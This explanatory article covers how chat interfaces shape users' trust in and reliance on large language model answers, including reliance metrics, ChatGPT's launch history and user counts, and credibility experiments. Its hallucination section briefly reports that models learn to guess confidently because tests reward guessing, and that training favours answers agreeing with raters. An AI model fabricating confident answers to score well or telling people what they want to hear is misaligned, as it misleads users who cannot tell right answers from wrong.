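# How chat interfaces affect trust in and reliance on the answers of large language models

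## What do trust, reliance and over-reliance mean when the tool is a chatbot?

A chat interface lets people use a computer program by conversation. The user types a message, the program replies, and the exchange stays on the screen so that later messages can build on it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have usually used large language models (LLMs), programs that answer questions, draft letters and write code, through chat interfaces. Researchers in human–computer interaction study how this design affects the degree to which users believe the answers and act on them, and whether users can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

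### The model and the window

An LLM is trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer by repeatedly adding a word or piece of a word that is likely to follow, until the answer is complete. This method is very good at producing well-formed sentences, but a sentence with the wrong year for a treaty has the same grammar and assured tone as one with the right year, so readers can't judge accuracy from fluency. Fluent output that is false or made up is usually called hallucination.

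Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the model to a student taking a hard exam. If a model cannot distinguish certain false statements from facts during training on text, it will produce some of the false ones. Most tests of models give a mark for a right answer and nothing for an admission of ignorance. A model with a one-in-five chance of being right therefore raises its expected score by guessing, and developers who tune for test scores end up with models that are good at guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which offers a questionnaire for rating how reliable a model seems, describes two other explanations alongside this one: a proof that no LLM can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and the finding that the human raters whose judgments shape later training prefer answers that agree with them. How often errors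 occur depends on the model and the question.

*Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) describes the standard layout of a chat window: a scrolling conversation of alternating messages, a box at the bottom for typing, and signs of activity such as a typing indicator or streaming, in which the reply appears word by word. Most chat systems keep no memory between turns, so the software sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. A mistake in the third reply is therefore still in the model's input when it produces the tenth.

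Chatbots also usually reply in the first person, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists word-by-word output among the cues that make a system seem human. A larger difference from earlier tools is that a chatbot often returns one composed answer before it shows any source, whereas a search engine returns documents that the user can compare. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) points out that the same assistant may make a claim, name the authority behind it and describe the evidence. For example, a user may read that applications close on Friday "according to the official notice" without seeing the notice itself.

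### An attitude and a behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude about how dependable a system or one of its answers is, and reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer or acting on it. In their review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely, as LLMs are for almost everyone who uses them.

Trust and reliance don't always go together. A student with an hour left before a deadline may paste in a paragraph that she only half believes, and a pharmacist may think highly of a chatbot and still look up every dose. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system, whatever they think of it.

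*Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), Microsoft's synthesis of about 50 papers, defines appropriate reliance as users accepting the system's correct outputs and rejecting its incorrect ones. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and its rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Under-reliance is rejecting a right answer, and its rate is the share of right answers that people reject. Discernment is the share of right answers people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept, so someone who accepts 90% of both has none. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court sanctioned lawyers for submitting judicial decisions that an AI system had invented. By this definition the lawyers over-relied on the tool, whatever they thought of it.

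Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that the literature has not defined appropriate reliance well. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which happens to be wrong. Under a definition based on outcomes, this reliance is inappropriate, even though following the AI was clearly sensible. Fok and Weld propose judging the strategy instead, so that relying on the AI is appropriate when it can be expected to do better than the person would alone. Passi and colleagues think this definition suits generative AI better, since its answers are often partly right. It is harder to use in experiments because researchers must decide what the user should have expected, and most studies judge outcomes.

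An over-reliance rate is therefore best read as a measure of how often users accept a model's errors, not of how sensible those users are. If a model errs once in a thousand answers, a reasonable user might accept every one of its errors, depending on how much effort checking takes and how much harm an error would do.

### What the measures catch and miss

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the tool. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025), 115 students at the University of Edinburgh rated their trust on a five-point scale. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week averaged 3.43, and less frequent users averaged 2.85. The paper defines trust as "calibrated reliance", but a survey can't show whether students relied on ChatGPT's answers or whether the frequent users' higher trust was deserved. Credibility ratings are also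 self-reports, in which readers score how accurate or believable a single text seems. They show whether readers can tell true texts from false ones only if the study includes both and compares their scores.

Ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In the experiment behind *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the system also followed its advice more often (correlation 0.425). Their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust and confidence scores do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

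The most common behavioural measure of reliance is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the system's. It cannot distinguish someone who followed the system from someone who already knew the answer. To separate the two, researchers ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's and count how often people switch. For numerical estimates, they can measure the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves toward the AI's answer. Someone who guesses 100, sees 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a two-step procedure of this kind. The procedure is an awkward fit for chatbots because people often open a chat when they have no answer yet, and having to commit to one first may make them think harder than they otherwise would. Neither agreement nor switching measures appropriate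 reliance unless the researcher splits the results by whether the system was right.

Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported, has a different weakness because it combines the model's quality, the user's knowledge and the user's choices about when to follow the model. Someone who accepts every answer from an excellent model will score very well.

A measured over-reliance rate depends on the questions as much as on the people or the interface. Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional LLM called Theta, which was wrong half the time by design. They recorded agreement, accuracy, clicks on sources, minutes spent and confidence. When Theta gave an answer with no explanation or source, participants agreed with 67.2% of its right answers and 78.2%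 of its wrong ones, a discernment of minus 11 points. People normally do better than this, but the researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer tended to sound more plausible. In their earlier interview study, 16 people put three questions each to ChatGPT and could chat as long as they liked. They ended up agreeing with 33 of its 34 right first answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones, a positive gap of about 28 points, though 13 wrong answers is a very small sample.

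Clicks and time are indirect measures of how much effort people put into checking an answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. They logged the web pages participants visited through a browser extension, which is more dependable than asking them afterwards. Excluding visits to other AI tools, 82 participants opened web pages on all six questions and 63 on none, so an average number of visits would describe few of them. People can also check a source and still get the answer wrong. In Kim and colleagues' interview study, participants checked sources in 30 instances and still settled on ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of them. Others may check without clicking, by relying on memory or using another device. Time is even harder to interpret, because a long pause may mean careful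 verification, slow reading or an interruption such as a phone call.

Records of real conversations avoid the artificiality of laboratory studies but omit most of the information needed to assess trust and reliance. Biswas and Lin classified users' next messages in 489,283 exchanges. Where the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of the messages asked for support or disputed the answer. The rest were classified as accepting, which means only that the user continued without a visible objection. That group would include both users who looked the matter up in another tab and found the answer correct and users who never considered whether it was correct. The logs do not record source clicks or users' private beliefs, and they do not show whether a user's objection was right.

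All of these measures are harder to apply to longer tasks. A chatbot's reply may be right in outline but wrong in one figure, and a user may keep the outline, drop the figure and borrow a phrase two turns later, so there is no single moment of acceptance to count. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in an LLM's replies and logged the clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting of 77 people as they solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip. Participants who let more errors through tended to skip the opening instructions and to copy and paste often, while those who caught more read the task closely and edited what they pasted. These are correlations, and being in a hurry may explain both the habits and the missed errors. Even so, the study is closer to ordinary chatbot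 use than the short questions with one right answer that produced most of the precise figures on over-reliance.

### Why less trust is not better reliance

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The user rejects the other eight and, working alone, gets half of those questions right. The user's final score is 76 plus 4, or 80, the same as if they had accepted every answer.

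A designer might add a cue that makes people warier of every answer, or one that helps them pick out the wrong answers.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Discernment | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 76 | 16 | 80% | 5% | 15 points | 80 |
| Cue that lowers trust across the board | 60 | 12 | 60% | 25% | 15 points | 74 |
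| Cue that helps people discriminate | 74 | 8 | 40% | 7.5% | 52.5 points | 83 |

The cue that lowers trust leaves the user worse off, but a researcher who reported only over-reliance would call it a success because that rate falls from 80% to 60%. A user with a 50% chance of getting a question right alone loses half a point on average for each additional right answer rejected and gains half a point for each additional wrong answer rejected. The cue that lowers trust leads the user to reject 16 more right answers and only 4 more wrong ones, for a net loss of 6 points. The discriminating cue leads the user to reject 2 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones, for a net gain of 3 points.

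In general, if a cue cuts acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points, accuracy rises only when users working alone on the rejected questions are more accurate than the model. Making users more suspicious of every answer therefore lowers accuracy when the model is better than they are.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they follow the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always on the best occasions. Discrimination loss is how far the person falls short of this ideal, and reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker still loses by following the AI too often or too seldom. Without separating the two losses,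 the same result can support opposite diagnoses. The user who scores 74 does better than a person working alone but worse than the model, which looks like too little reliance, yet accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers, which looks like too much.

An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise merely because people follow more of the advice, as long as most of the advice is good. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised this score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

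Yazan and colleagues found the corresponding pattern for trust. Their chatbot was right on half the questions. Participants who reported more trust in chatbots were more often correct when it was right and less often correct when it was wrong, and trust had no detectable effect on accuracy across all the questions. The researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have affected the ratings. Had the chatbot been right on four questions in five, the more trusting participants would probably have scored higher than the less trusting ones, without being any better at spotting its mistakes.

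## How much did the chat interface contribute to ChatGPT's uptake?

The chat window doesn't account for all of ChatGPT's uptake, because OpenAI also changed the training, the price and the audience. The dates do fit the popular explanation that OpenAI succeeded by putting a chat window on a model it already had. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and OpenAI sold access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers' programs send text to a model and receive text back. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, came out in January 2022. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, running on a version of GPT-3.5, some months after the GPT-3.5 models reached developers.

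### From completing a text to asking a question

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received. A tenant who wanted it to write to her landlord about a broken boiler would do best to type the opening of a document containing that email, such as "Polite email from a tenant asking her landlord to repair the boiler this week. Dear Mr Hughes," and let the model continue. If she typed "Can you write to my landlord about the boiler?", she might get the email, or she might get more questions about landlords, because one question often follows another in the text the model learned from. In ChatGPT, she types the question and gets the email. If it sounds too stern, she types "friendlier, please" and gets a softer draft.

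However, InstructGPT could already handle plain requests about ten months before ChatGPT's boom. Letting users ask for what they wanted, instead of writing text for the model to complete, therefore didn't set off a boom when it was introduced. Registered users could also try OpenAI's models without writing code, on a web page called the Playground. But the Playground was part of the service for developers, and Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, points out that OpenAI hadn't pitched any of the earlier versions to the public.

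OpenAI also changed the training. For ChatGPT, it had people write both sides of conversations and mixed these with InstructGPT's training examples, which it converted into dialogue. Trainers ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI then trained a second model to predict the rankings and tuned ChatGPT to write replies that this model would rank highly. OpenAI had also used this ranking and tuning procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, for InstructGPT.

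In its ChatGPT launch post, OpenAI (2022) compared how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered the same request, to tell the user about Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT's answer described him as very excited to be there. ChatGPT's answer noted that Columbus died in 1506, then described an imagined visit anyway. Because the request was the same, the better answer came from the training and not from the chat interface. However, OpenAI chose the example, and one example can't show how often ChatGPT caught a false premise.

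### A launch that OpenAI expected little from

According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a team at OpenAI started building the chatbot in early 2022 because human dialogue would supply constant feedback for improving the model. Beta testers were less enthusiastic than the company had hoped. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told Kahn that they didn't know what they were supposed to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried building expert chatbots for particular professions, but ran into problems, including a lack of suitable data, and returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes (quoted in Nolan, *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'*).

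Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced ChatGPT as an early demo with a lot of limitations. In the same announcement, he predicted that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal", because people could get even complex things they wanted by talking to a computer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He wrote this before anyone knew how the launch would go, so hindsight didn't shape it, as it may have shaped later explanations. But he was writing about language in general, by voice or text, and older models also took language as input.

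OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). More than a million people used it within five days. Kahn compares this with the ten months Facebook took to reach its first million users, though Facebook was at first open only to Harvard students.

Estimates of the number of users over the next few weeks vary widely. Forbes' *THE A.I. ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW*, from early 2023, put it at more than 5 million, while Heaven (2023), in *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from*, cites estimates of 100 million in January. Forbes also reports that some people couldn't get in because the servers were full, so even an exact count would have understated demand. OpenAI's own figures for later dates appear in Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users,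 says Altman* (2025), an agency report on CTV News, The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

| Date | Users | Period counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five days | over 1 million | since launch | Kahn |
| January 2023 | 100 million (outside estimates) | month | Heaven |
| Within a year of launch | 100 million | week | The News in Data |
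| October 2025 | over 800 million | week | Tech.eu |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | week | CTV News |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | week | The News in Data |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | week | OpenAI |

A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one because it leaves out people who used the product only in some other week of the month. Willison's anniversary post gives the 800 million as a monthly figure, although Altman said "every week". The 1.2 billion users may not be 1.2 billion different people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in OpenAI's September 2025 usage study, which counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. A person who had two accounts or cleared their cookies could therefore be counted twice. It isn't clear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

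The twelvefold growth since 2023 is weak evidence of the chat interface's effect, because people typed messages and read replies throughout that period while OpenAI replaced the underlying models several times. The interface is a more plausible explanation for the first few months, when OpenAI suddenly gained a mass audience after selling similar models for two years.

### What the makers credited

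John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who helped make ChatGPT, told Heaven in an early 2023 interview for MIT Technology Review that ChatGPT and the earlier models did not differ much in raw ability on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. He also said that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent", which it learned to do in training. His comments were therefore not only about the chat interface, although people often quote the first remark as if it were. A benchmark made of single questions would also not measure an improvement in how well a model handles later messages in a conversation.

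Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, said that adding conversational data to the training had a big positive effect. He was describing the product's quality, so his remark doesn't show that the data brought in users. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, answered "We don't know" when asked what was driving the spread. He said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, and that ChatGPT differed in that it talked in dialogue, was easy to reach through a chat interface and was better at doing what people wanted.

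Brockman gave another explanation a few months later. He said in a podcast quoted by Fortune (2023) that every business is "a language business", so a tool that adds a little value to existing language work can spread very widely. This may be true, but GPT-3 also worked with language and had been available since 2020 without spreading this way.

### Free access, screenshots and timing

OpenAI made the research preview free and open to anyone. Price still matters a lot. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg in December 2026, reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million pay, so roughly eleven in twelve use ChatGPT for free. Some of them would presumably pay if they had to, but ChatGPT would surely have far fewer users without a free version.

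ChatGPT's answers were also easy to share, partly because a chat window puts the request directly above the reply, so one screenshot captures both. Schulman recalled that his Twitter feed filled up with screenshots in the days after the release. Kahn lists uses from the first 24 hours, including debugging a program, writing a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, scripting a Seinfeld episode and answering a dermatologist's medical questions. Anyone who saw a screenshot learned one thing ChatGPT could do and roughly what to type to get it. The beta testers, who weren't sure what to talk about, had no public stream of examples to copy.

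The timing was good too. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion had already drawn attention to generative AI in 2022, and according to the Forbes account that Willison quotes, their success was one reason OpenAI returned to the chatbot it had shelved. Kahn mentions a more cynical explanation, which OpenAI denies, that the company wanted publicity while it was raising money. That motive might explain when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but not why a million people started using it.

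### Why one launch can't separate the causes

InstructGPT in October 2022 and ChatGPT in December differed in interface, training method, price and audience. Any of these differences, or some combination of them, could have produced the jump in use, but the history does rule out a few simple explanations.

A chat window alone was not enough to make a chatbot popular. Fedus said there had been so many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot that he knew the odds were against ChatGPT. A capable model without a public chat product wasn't enough either, as was the case with InstructGPT. The beta test comes closest to isolating the effect of the chat window, since testers used it before the publicity, but ChatGPT's makers recall the testers' reactions differently. Brockman recalled lukewarm testers, while Fedus said the private beta had given the team confidence that people might enjoy the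 product, and Schulman said testers of earlier versions had positive impressions. They may have been thinking of different versions or groups of testers.

ChatGPT can also be compared with later products, nearly all of which have a chat window. The News in Data calculates that Meta AI reached a billion monthly users 20 months after its launch and Google's Gemini did so in about 41, by the companies' own counts. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users, which is a harder target. Meta AI and Gemini are built into apps and phones that people already used. In May 2026, Sensor Tower, a market research firm, applied one method to every app and estimated 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Anthropic's Claude. ChatGPT therefore had more than four times as many users as Claude, though both have much the same kind of chat window. The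 companies also differ in distribution, how early they started, reputation and model quality, and none of the figures shows how any of the products would have done without chat.

It is also impossible to describe the chat interface's contribution to ChatGPT's uptake with a single percentage if its effect depended on the model behind it, which seems likely. A chat window is of little use if the model cannot keep track of the conversation, and training on dialogue is partly wasted if users have to paste in the whole conversation each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a completion box attracts 1 million people whichever model is behind it, while a chat window attracts 2 million with an older model and 50 million with one trained on dialogue. The window then adds 1 million users with the older model and 49 million with the dialogue-trained one.

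An experiment could have measured how much the chat interface contributed to ChatGPT's uptake. OpenAI could have randomly assigned new visitors to a plain box for single requests or a chat window, each with either the instruction-trained or the dialogue-trained model, and counted how many came back a week and a month later. Charging half of each group a small fee would have tested the effect of price as well. The effect of shared screenshots is harder to measure because people in one group can see what people in another post, so researchers would have to assign whole towns or universities to one version. Researchers probably can't recreate the conditions of 2022, when most people had never used a capable chatbot. They can still compare interfaces that use the same model, but they would be measuring the preferences of people who are used to chat.

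### Is chat a good interface?

Many interface designers still consider chat a poor way to operate a computer, despite ChatGPT's popularity. An empty text box doesn't show what the program can do, whereas a menu or toolbar does. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen has included "recognition rather than recall" in his rules for interfaces since the 1990s, and a chat window requires users to recall a lot. They also have to put their needs into words. Someone who wants a photograph slightly brighter can drag a slider until it looks right. In a chat, they have to find a phrase for "slightly", wait for the result and try another phrase if it looks wrong.

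OpenAI's experience gives these critics some support. Its beta testers had the first problem. On the second, OpenAI admitted in its launch post that ChatGPT was sensitive to wording, and that it might claim not to know an answer and then answer correctly after a slight rephrase. A user who happened on the bad phrasing could easily conclude that the program lacked an ability it had, and so under-rely on it. A labelled button would have avoided this.

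One argument for chat is that designers can only make buttons for tasks they have thought of. Nobody at OpenAI could have designed a menu that covered cookie recipes, sitcom scripts, faulty code and everything else people tried on the first day. The text box accepts all of these requests, and people who already send messages don't need to be taught how to use it. Schulman's remark about going back and forth answers the complaint about wording, since users who can react to a draft don't have to describe what they want perfectly the first time. Leike added that training encouraged the model to ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear. At launch, however, ChatGPT usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking, according to the post, so users had to spot and correct bad guesses themselves.

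Follow-up messages work well when the user can see what is wrong with a reply. The tenant can tell that her email is too stern, but if ChatGPT gets the legal deadline for repairs wrong, she sees a normal-looking date and has no reason to send another message. The feature that best answers the designers' complaint therefore helps users get the reply they wanted but does much less to correct false statements. Schulman told Heaven that the team's biggest concern before release was the model's tendency to fabricate, and OpenAI's launch post warned of wrong answers that sound plausible. In a March 2023 interview, Axios' *Checking in with Open AI* (2023), an OpenAI founder said that one unsolved problem in interface design was how to keep people from relying too much on outputs when the stakes are high.

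ChatGPT's billion users are evidence that people can manage with a text box, but not that they would do worse with another interface. Testing that requires giving people the same task in both forms, as researchers have done with conversational and graphical interfaces for industrial work. The answer may well differ between writing an email and brightening a photograph. OpenAI no longer treats plain chat as sufficient for everything. At its developer conference in September 2026, it announced more customisation through plugins and let developers launch their own products inside ChatGPT, which it now describes as a shared surface for people and AI agents.

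## Does a conversational, human-like reply make the same information more believable?

In several experiments, people found false statements more believable in a conversation than on an ordinary page, but the effect was often small and didn't appear every time. Researchers test for it by showing people the same text in different formats, so the wording can't explain any difference in their ratings.

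### An encyclopedia page, a chatbot and a voice assistant

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,222 participants. They received short answers to questions such as how many people died when the Titanic sank, either on an encyclopedia page, in screen recordings of a chatbot typing them out, or from a voice assistant. Half of each person's answers were accurate and half contained planted errors. Some errors were wrong facts, while others were contradictions that people could notice without knowing the subject. For example, the answer about meeting a wolf recommended making loud noises to avoid being noticed. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

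In both experiments, people rated the accurate answers above the flawed ones, but the gap was smaller for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia page. For the text chatbot, the gap did not differ significantly from the page's in the first experiment (556 people, p = 0.212) but was significantly smaller in the second (666 people, p = 0.029). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the format had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The first result doesn't show that the formats were equal, because both experiments may have measured the same small effect that was significant only in the second. The abstract says that people were better at detecting inaccuracies in static text than with either the voice assistant or the text chatbot, but for the chatbot only the second experiment supports this.

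Even with the voice assistant included, the format had a modest effect on how much higher people rated accurate answers than flawed ones. Anderl and colleagues report partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. An answer's accuracy explained 22% in the first experiment and 6% in the second. The format's effect on the gap between accurate and flawed answers explained 3% and 2%.

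The reputations of ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia don't seem to explain this. In the second experiment, removing the brand names for some participants made no detectable difference. When asked about sources in general, participants in both experiments rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy than chatbots or voice assistants, but they tended to find individual answers more credible when a chatbot or voice assistant gave them. A person who says they don't trust ChatGPT much may therefore still believe what it tells them.

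### Social presence and ease of reading

One possible explanation is social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. People in a conversation normally assume that the other is trying to tell the truth, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quality. A chatbot that types its reply as if someone were at a keyboard may prompt the same assumption. Another possible explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a message. Earlier research found that people tend to believe a message more when it is easy to process, and simple words or large type alone can make it easier.

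The experiments give some support to the first explanation. On a seven-point scale, social presence averaged 3.72 for the typing chatbot and 2.49 for the encyclopedia page in the first experiment, and 3.53 and 2.56 in the second. The chatbot scored clearly higher, but still below the midpoint of 4. Processing fluency was almost the same for the two text formats (5.95 and 5.97 in the first experiment, 5.77 and 5.90 in the second), so it can't explain much of the difference between them. Fluency was lower for the voice assistant, which people found harder to follow.

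Anderl and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the formats' effect on credibility came through social presence. The analysis multiplies the estimated effect of a format on social presence by the strength of the association between social presence and credibility among people who saw the same format. In this analysis, social presence accounted for part of the conversational formats' effect. However, the researchers randomly assigned people to formats, not to levels of social presence, so the association may have another cause. For example, people who feel that a chatbot is intelligent may also give high ratings to everything. Participants also reported social presence only after rating all the answers, so believing the answers may have made the chatbot seem more intelligent.

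The analysis also used credibility as its outcome, not discernment, so even if social presence does make people believe chatbots more, that wouldn't explain why they become worse at telling accurate answers from flawed ones. Anderl and colleagues suggest experiments that change the suspected causes directly, for example by making a voice sound more mechanical or by reminding readers that humans wrote the encyclopedia.

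Another explanation is that a conversational style makes people less likely to doubt a chatbot for being a machine. Many people believe that machines lack human intuition and judgment, which researchers call the negative machine heuristic. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people applied this belief less as a chatbot became more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

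### False health claims in an article, a chat and a forum

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a larger effect on how well people told true health information from false. They showed 405 people four short texts in Polish, as images of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. They followed a fact-checking service in classifying two texts as true and two as false. The true texts said that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections and that soaking the feet in warm water helps with a fever. Of the false texts, one promoted urine therapy and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

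| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

Participants rated the false texts higher in the ChatGPT conversation than in the article, but the format made no detectable difference to their ratings of the true texts. The gap between true and false ratings was therefore about half as large in the conversation. Participants still leaned towards disbelieving the false texts in ChatGPT, with a rating of 2.56, below the midpoint of 3. The change in the gap corresponds to a partial eta squared of 0.07, more than twice the figure in either of Anderl and colleagues' experiments.

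Averaged over true and false texts, the ChatGPT conversation scored 2.82 for credibility and the article 2.67. The difference was not significant, so the data did not support the researchers' prediction that people would find texts in the ChatGPT format more credible overall. The average alone does not show the effect on false claims.

The false claims were most believable in the forum post, which involved no AI, so people's ideas about AI, such as a belief that computers are objective, probably don't explain the whole effect. The forum post and the chatbot's reply may have scored higher than the article because both are conversational. But the two formats could also have raised belief for different reasons. The forum post had a username that suggested health expertise, and readers may find other people's experiences reassuring.

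The article may instead have lowered belief in the false claims, rather than the conversations raising it. Readers may expect an article to meet certain standards, so praise for urine therapy could look out of place there but unremarkable on a forum. The article also had a photograph and sharing buttons, which the ChatGPT version lacked. A plain-text version would have helped to show which format affected the ratings.

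A smaller problem is that the researchers excluded 49 people who later misidentified the format they had seen. This is a reasonable check on attention, but it can make randomly assigned groups less comparable if one format is easier to mistake for another. After the exclusions, the forum group had 118 people and the ChatGPT group had 146.

Experience with LLMs didn't seem to protect people from believing the false texts. Among those who saw the ChatGPT version, how often they used LLMs was almost unrelated to how credible they found those texts (a correlation of −0.06).

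### Accurate texts and streaming

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed 606 people images of four texts in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or as plain text. They found no significant differences between the formats in how competent, trustworthy, clear or engaging the texts seemed. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three.

This null result is consistent with the results on false claims, because all the texts were accurate. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also found no effect on true texts. The topics, including Canada and the Academy Awards, were uncontroversial, and there was little room for a chat window to raise the ratings, which were already above 4. Giving similar ratings to similarly accurate texts is reasonable, so the ratings are weak evidence for the paper's warning that readers don't look critically at text they know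 comes from ChatGPT. The study can't show how readers would have reacted to errors.

Wikipedia's editors wrote half of the texts and ChatGPT wrote the other half. Participants read ChatGPT's texts faster and found them clearer and slightly more engaging, but not more competent or trustworthy. This is some evidence against the idea that processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a text, makes chatbots believable.

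Huschens and colleagues used still images of a ChatGPT window, so the text didn't stream. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested something close to streaming with 1,059 people in Germany. Participants received accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either from a chatbot called ChatAI or from a scientist. Half saw the conversation unfold gradually with typing indicators, and the other half saw everything at once under headings.

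People judged the source more objective and trustworthy, and the information more credible, when the conversation unfolded than when it was static. Greussing and colleagues had expected the unfolding version to seem less objective, because it would make a chatbot seem less like an impartial machine. The effect on objectivity did not differ detectably between the chatbot and the scientist. Switching from the static version to the unfolding one changed perceived objectivity about as much as switching from the chatbot to the scientist (standardised coefficients of 0.19 and 0.18). The researchers suggest that a quick reply may seem honest because it leaves little time to make up something misleading.

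Participants still trusted the scientist more than the chatbot (5.64 vs. 5.11 on a seven-point scale). Similarly, people trust otherwise identical search results less when they are labeled as AI. A chatbot's conversational format can therefore make it more credible, even if people trust it less because it is a chatbot.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of streaming. The encyclopedia page and the typing chatbot differed in layout as well as timing, and Greussing and colleagues' static version had headings that the chat lacked. A cleaner test would use the same chat window in both conditions, with the reply appearing word by word in one and all at once in the other. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used still images, and their results suggest that a chat can make false claims more believable without streaming.

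| Study | Comparison with chat | Average credibility in chat | Discernment in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderl and colleagues | encyclopedia page | higher for the typing chatbot and voice assistant combined | significantly worse for the typing chatbot in one of two experiments |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | online article | no significant difference | worse |
| Huschens and colleagues | Wikipedia page and plain text | no significant difference | not measured, all texts accurate |
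| Greussing and colleagues | the same text shown all at once | higher when the chat unfolded | not measured, all information accurate |

### Watching someone else's conversation

In all four studies, participants looked at a conversation they hadn't taken part in, so they didn't choose the question and couldn't ask the chatbot what it meant. Anderl and colleagues think the effect would probably be stronger in real use, because social presence may grow as people get used to a chatbot. This is plausible, but real use could also weaken the effect. People who ask their own question may know more about the subject or care more about the answer, and anyone puzzled by the advice about the wolf could ask why a loud noise would keep it from noticing them, or look it up. Anderl and colleagues excluded the 44 people who looked up information in their first experiment, because they wanted to measure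 unaided judgment.

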